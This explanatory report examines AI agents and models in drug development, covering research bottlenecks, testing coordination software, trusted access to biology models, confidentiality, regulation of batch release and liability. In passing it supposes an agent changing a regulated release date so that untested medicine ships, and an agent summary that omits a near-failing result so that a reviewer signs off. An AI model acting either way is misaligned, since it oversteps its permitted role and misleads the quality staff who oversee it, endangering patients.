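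Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a net saving of just over five hours.

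The survey probably overstates how much scientists use AI, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract frequent users. It also relies on the scientists' own estimates of the time they saved. Google sells AI models, but the finding about bottlenecks is more credible because it doesn't make its products look good.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that checking took the largest share of saved time in health and life sciences. Checking a prediction there often means running an experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to chemistry and that animal work is much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes experimental validation as expensive and slow.

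These findings help explain why OpenAI would want to move into later stages of drug development. If GPT-Rosalind helps a company propose twice as many molecules, but the company can afford only the same number of toxicology studies, most of the extra molecules will wait. Orchestra's software could help the company choose which ones to test and keep the studies on schedule, but it wouldn't provide more laboratory space, animals or patients. The survey covered scientists rather than program managers, so it doesn't show that poor coordination causes the backlog.

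### A fair test of Orchestra's software

Simply comparing programs before and after a company adopts Orchestra would be misleading. IQVIA's figure for the gaps between trials fell by 15 months from 2022 to 2024, as the industry recovered from the pandemic. A company that installed new software in 2022 could have credited it with most of that improvement.

A fair test needs a control group. Several drug companies could randomly assign some of their programs to use Orchestra while the rest kept their usual methods. The control programs should have ordinary planning software and, ideally, the money to hire an extra coordinator. Otherwise, any improvement might come only from replacing spreadsheets or from giving the programs extra attention.

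Measuring the whole length of a program would take a decade. Even a change in the gap between phases 2 and 3 would be hard to detect, because the gap varies so much. If its standard deviation is 12 months, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a two-month improvement would need about 560 programs in each group, far more than any one company has.

Site start-up is easier to measure because the trials in the Tufts study had about 50 sites each. If start-up times have a standard deviation of 12 weeks, a test could detect a three-week saving with about 250 sites in each group, or ten trials in all. It would need more sites if the same manager handled sites in both groups, since the manager might use what the agent found for one site to help another.

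For the rest of the program, the companies could record each delay as it occurred. For every late batch or study, an independent reviewer, who should not know which programs used Orchestra, would note when the first sign of trouble appeared in the records, when a manager learned of it, when the company acted, and how many days the program lost on its critical path. The test has to be live because replaying the records of a finished program, as suggested in section three, would show whether the agent notices delays but not whether managers use its warnings well.

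The companies should also publish the false alarms, the hours people spent checking the agent, and any mistakes that led to a wrong decision. They would have to choose the main measure before the test began, because if they track enough measures, some will improve by chance. If Orchestra found problems ten days earlier but the programs lost just as much time on the critical path, the software would have improved reporting without shortening drug development.

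## Access limits, confidential data and responsibility for decisions

To run that test, drug companies would have to give an AI lab access to the records of live programs. Better software can't remove the limits on sharing those records or letting a lab help run a program. The labs restrict who may use their strongest biology models, the plans are among a drug company's most closely guarded secrets, and regulators hold people responsible for certain decisions.

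### Biology that could help a weapon maker

A model that can design a protein to calm inflammation might also help someone make a toxin more dangerous. Both labs therefore restrict their strongest biology capabilities to vetted organizations or scientists, an arrangement called trusted access.

When reviewing applications for access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI looks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, an organization with controls against misuse, and a secure system limited to approved staff. An authorized representative applies, verifies the organization's identity and describes the research. If OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator must accept the terms, activate the model and choose which employees may use it. OpenAI also offers a workspace that it manages, so a small biotech firm without an Enterprise account can qualify.

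Users approved for the Discovery level need a further review before they can use the stronger Research models. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though the Discovery model is older. That makes sense if Discovery users have gone through less vetting.

Vetting an organization doesn't rule out a malicious employee, so OpenAI also limits the biological, chemical and cyber help that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives to approved users, monitors what they do and can revoke their access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a separate tier for organizations that want to use its general models for biology. Applicants must describe their organization and how they plan to use the models.

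Anthropic instead restricts access by selling the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos for vetted users. In August 2026, it was still blocking protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

The next version, introduced in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, sends questions about life-sciences research and development to one of the company's Opus models instead. Anthropic has also made its biology safeguards more precise, and they now interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than when Fable 5 launched. This helps students and patients more than drug companies, whose questions are mostly about research and development.

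Vetted scientists can avoid the redirection through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which gives them access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organizations could use it. That would have been a problem for Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that agreed that month to test Claude Science. Anthropic was working with the government to admit foreign partners. By November, life-sciences researchers could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

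The safeguards only slightly reduce performance on scientific work in general. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks for agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards probably reduce performance more on protein design. Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 on that work, but it measured Opus with the safeguards off. A company outside the program can't count on getting either result.

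Coordination software raises this problem much less. Knowing that a toxicology report is three weeks late would not help someone make a weapon, and an agent can calculate a new filing date without designing anything. General models can do most of this work, so a company could probably use the software without special approval, unless it wanted GPT-Rosalind or Mythos to interpret the scientific reports.

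Some documents in a program would still look dangerous to an automated safeguard. Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known and also an approved medicine, best known as Botox. A contractor's report on how to produce more of it for a legitimate project could trigger a block. A scientist who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or try another tool, but an agent that reads messages overnight might skip the report and leave the plan unchanged. If the agent read 1,000 documents a month and a safeguard wrongly blocked one in 500, it would miss two a month, and one of them might be the notice of a failed batch. The software would need to alert a person to every document it couldn't read.

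### What a program plan gives away

A program plan shows which target a company is pursuing, when it expects results and what has gone wrong. Patents and trial registries eventually reveal some of this, but usually not the internal dates or the failed experiments. A competitor that knew a phase 2 trial would finish six months late could speed up its own trial and reach doctors first. If the company's shares trade publicly, an unannounced failure is also inside information, because anyone who knew about it could sell before the price fell.

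The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as biotech to build superhuman AI in those fields, but that many companies are wary of trusting them with it. So far, that hasn't kept large drug makers away. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it works with nine of the top ten drug companies, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc*. A company can also use Claude while limiting what it shares, for example by having it draft a trial report that is about to go to the regulator without showing it the rest of the program.

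OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, though a customer could agree to allow it. A contract that Anthropic offers to schools is firmer, because it bars Anthropic from training models on what the customer enters or on the output. It also lets the customer keep the rights to its inputs and own the output. A drug company would want the same wording in its own contract, since the school contract doesn't cover it.

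The labs' promises on data retention vary by product. Under zero data retention, the supplier keeps no copy of prompts and answers, but customers approved for GPT-Rosalind have to arrange this separately with OpenAI. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention from its launch. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mentions an interim exception only for customers in its cybersecurity program who already had zero retention, so drug researchers apparently have to accept the 30 days for now.

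The most sensitive design work may therefore also leave the longest record with the supplier. Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks run there, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including some in health care, and began introducing it in phases in the fall.

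Zero retention would solve less of the problem for coordination software, which has to store a plan's dates, contracts and budgets in a database for years, even if the model retains no prompts. A customer would need to know who hosts that database, which of the supplier's employees can open it, and how to get the data back when the contract ends. OpenAI hasn't released its tools based on Orchestra, and their terms may differ from those for GPT-Rosalind.

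The supplier also has to keep each client's data confidential from the others. Access controls can stop one company from opening another's files, but a statistic calculated from several clients' data can still reveal information about one of them. Suppose two clients use the same CRO for a rare type of animal study, and the software reports an average delay of five weeks. A client whose own study was two weeks late can work out that the other's was eight weeks late. A ban on training models on client data wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because calculating an average isn't training.

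Such averages would also be among the most useful things a supplier could offer, since few companies run enough studies to judge how punctual a contractor is. A supplier could reduce the risk by publishing an average only when it covers, say, ten or more clients, and by letting companies opt out. It might then have nothing to publish for rare types of study.

### A supplier with drugs of its own

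Anthropic runs its own drug programs, so it has a conflict of interest that a seller of ordinary planning software doesn't have. A client might worry that someone at Anthropic would see an unpublished target and start work on it. Anthropic could also learn that a client's approach had failed and avoid repeating it. This second use would be much harder to detect, because the evidence would be an experiment that Anthropic didn't run.

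Anthropic says the same life-sciences team handles its research partnerships and its own drug discovery. If the same scientists do both, a ban on copying files wouldn't be enough to protect a partner's confidential data, because a scientist who has spent three months learning why the partner's antibody failed can't forget it when choosing the next project.

Anthropic has a good answer to part of this concern. It says it isn't competing with drug companies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, it works on diseases they consider unprofitable and is concentrating on early work before human trials. It also has a financial reason not to steal a client's drug target. If one client proved that it had, the others might leave, and Anthropic would have risked its whole life-sciences business for a drug that would probably fail in trials.

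Drug companies already trust outsiders in a similar position. A large CRO may run trials for several competitors at once, and a CDMO may make rival drugs in the same building. Drug companies rely on contracts, separate teams and audits. But most CROs don't develop their own medicines, so they have less use for what they learn.

The answer is therefore convincing for Anthropic's current programs but weaker as a promise about later ones. A disease can become profitable when a new treatment works or an insurer agrees to a high price, and a protein that matters in a rare muscle disease may also matter in a common one. A client could ask Anthropic to name the diseases it is working on, keep its drug researchers away from client data, and let an outside auditor check the access logs. If the client is working on the same disease as Anthropic, the simplest protection would be to use another supplier.

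If a lab ever negotiated royalties, they would create a different conflict. Suppose a drug's last trial would cost $100 million, and the drug has a 10% chance of an approval worth $500 million to the drug company. The expected return is $50 million, less than the trial's cost, so the company should stop. But a lab whose royalty would be worth $10 million on approval expects to gain $1 million if the trial goes ahead, and it pays none of the cost. The lab would prefer to continue, and the company may be using the lab's software to help decide whether to stop. A lab paid a fixed fee for its software has no such stake in any one drug, although it still loses a customer if the whole program closes.

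### What regulators require for a batch

GxP is the set of good-practice rules that regulators enforce for laboratories, trials and manufacturing. The x stands for the field, so GMP is good manufacturing practice and GCP is good clinical practice. The rules are meant to ensure that a drug matches its label, that trials protect their participants, and that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

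In the failed-batch example from section two, the release tests on the second batch end in week 50, but the batch isn't yet ready for patients. A person responsible for quality, independent of the production staff, first has to compare the results with the limits set in advance, check the manufacturing records and make sure that someone has explained anything unusual, and then release or reject the batch. In the EU, a specially trained professional called a Qualified Person must certify the batch.

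If the company keeps these records electronically, US rules known as Part 11 apply. The company must test that the system works as intended and limit who can use it. The system must log who created or changed a record and when, without hiding the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or review. If someone corrects a purity result from 96.4% to 98.4%, an inspector should be able to see both numbers and who made the change.

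An AI agent can act under a person's account, so if it changes a result after reading an email, the log might name an employee who never saw the email. The agent would need its own identity in the log, and it shouldn't be able to sign for anyone.

### The two drafts on AI

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI used to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for operational efficiencies, such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting a submission, provided that these uses don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Most of what Orchestra describes, including tracking timelines and comparing spending with the budget, appears to fit the operational exclusion.

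For AI that the draft covers, a company would first define the question and the model's role in answering it. It would then judge the risk from how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Based on that risk, it would plan tests, run them, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

One of FDA's examples is a model that uses images to check how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A badly filled vial could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequences are serious. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, so the model isn't the only safeguard. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that summarizes release tests. The agent would have little influence if the quality reviewer checks the original results, but a lot if the reviewer reads only the summary.

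The European Commission took a stricter approach to manufacturing in July 2025, when it published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide. The draft would allow AI in critical tasks, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model doesn't keep learning during use and always gives the same output for the same input. It would bar generative AI and large language models from critical tasks but allow them in less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

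Under that draft, neither GPT-Rosalind nor Claude could be used to decide whether to release a batch in the EU, though either could be used to help prepare the documents for the Qualified Person. FDA's draft would let a company argue that a language model was reliable enough for a particular use, so the difference matters to companies that sell in both markets.

Public comment on both texts closed in 2025, in April and October. Neither draft was binding, and the final wording may differ. FDA guidance consists of recommendations even when final, whereas EU inspectors would apply a final annex as part of the GMP guide.

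Enveda's use of Claude to check manufacturing documents, described in section six, shows how hard it is to define human review. People checked the output, but covering 1,061 pages in under three hours left them only about ten seconds a page, compared with nearly a minute and a half before. They presumably concentrated on the problems Claude had flagged and read little of the rest. If so, Claude's output in effect determined which pages a person didn't need to read. A company relying on this for batch release would need much more evidence than that one small test.

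### When a new date becomes a regulated decision

An agent that changes a date may be doing office work or making a regulated decision, depending on what the change leads to. The table again uses the failed batch as an example.

| Agent's action | Kind of work | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecast arrival from week 28 to week 52 | Office work | Program manager |
| Ask the CRO to stop the paid rush on its report | Office work, if the study itself doesn't change | Program manager |
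| Cut the investigation of the failed batch from four weeks to two | Regulated | Quality staff |
| Mark the batch as released in week 49, before the last test | Regulated | Quality staff |
| Move a participant's safety blood test by two weeks to suit the new schedule | Regulated | Trial doctors and the sponsor, with ethics review if the trial plan changes |

All five changes can look alike on a screen. A program manager may treat "release" as a milestone with a date, while the warehouse treats it as permission to ship. If the two systems share that field, an agent that moves the date to keep the plan tidy could send untested medicine to a clinic. The simplest protection is to let the planning software read the quality system but never write to it. The agent could then forecast a release in week 50, but the batch would stay locked until someone signed.

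An agent with read-only access can still affect a regulated decision by leaving information out. If its summary for a quality reviewer includes reassuring results but omits one that nearly failed, the reviewer may sign off too soon. The company would therefore have to treat that summary as more than an operational efficiency, even if the same model uses the same tools to write budget reports.

### Who answers for an error

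The sponsor remains responsible to the regulator for the trial, whichever software it uses. US rules allow the sponsor to transfer duties to a CRO in writing, and any duty the agreement doesn't list stays with the sponsor. The CRO answers to FDA for the duties it has accepted. A CDMO is responsible for following GMP in its own plant, and the doctors who run the trial are responsible for the participants in their care. These responsibilities would still apply if an AI agent made a change.

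A software supplier is instead normally liable to its customer under their contract, which often caps damages. Suppose an agent's mistake delays a first trial by 60 days. Based on the values in section seven, the delay would cost the drug company at least $2 million in expected sales. If the contract caps damages at one year's fees, or $300,000, the drug company bears most of the loss.

This gives the labs a reason not to run drug programs themselves. As long as OpenAI sells software that prepares options for a manager, it can leave the decision and most of the liability with the client. If it accepted a sponsor's duties, such as monitoring a trial, it would begin to resemble a CRO. It would then need trained staff, written procedures and records ready for inspection, which a better model would not provide.

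### The health department's Claude ban

Drug companies also have to consider that a model may suddenly become unavailable. In March 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to stop using Claude, as President Donald Trump sought to exclude Anthropic from the federal government. Since the previous summer, staff at the FDA, which is part of the department, had been using a Claude-based tool called Elsa to speed up drug reviews. Fierce Healthcare reported only that the ban might affect those reviews.

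The instruction applied to the department's employees, so it did not stop drug companies from using Claude or filing documents that Claude had helped write. FDA reviewers could also go back to reading applications without Elsa, as they had before it existed. An agency that had stored its only record of deadlines in the tool would have had more trouble.

Private customers also lost access to Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations after the government approved. A drug program can last more than ten years, so a company that coordinates one with an agent should keep the plan in a form that people and other software can read.

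Replacing the model is harder in regulated work because the company has to test the new one before relying on it. The company might have to repeat this testing regularly even without a ban, since Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. A company could keep using an old version for as long as the supplier offers it, but a trial that began with Mythos 5 might still have years to run when Anthropic retires the model.
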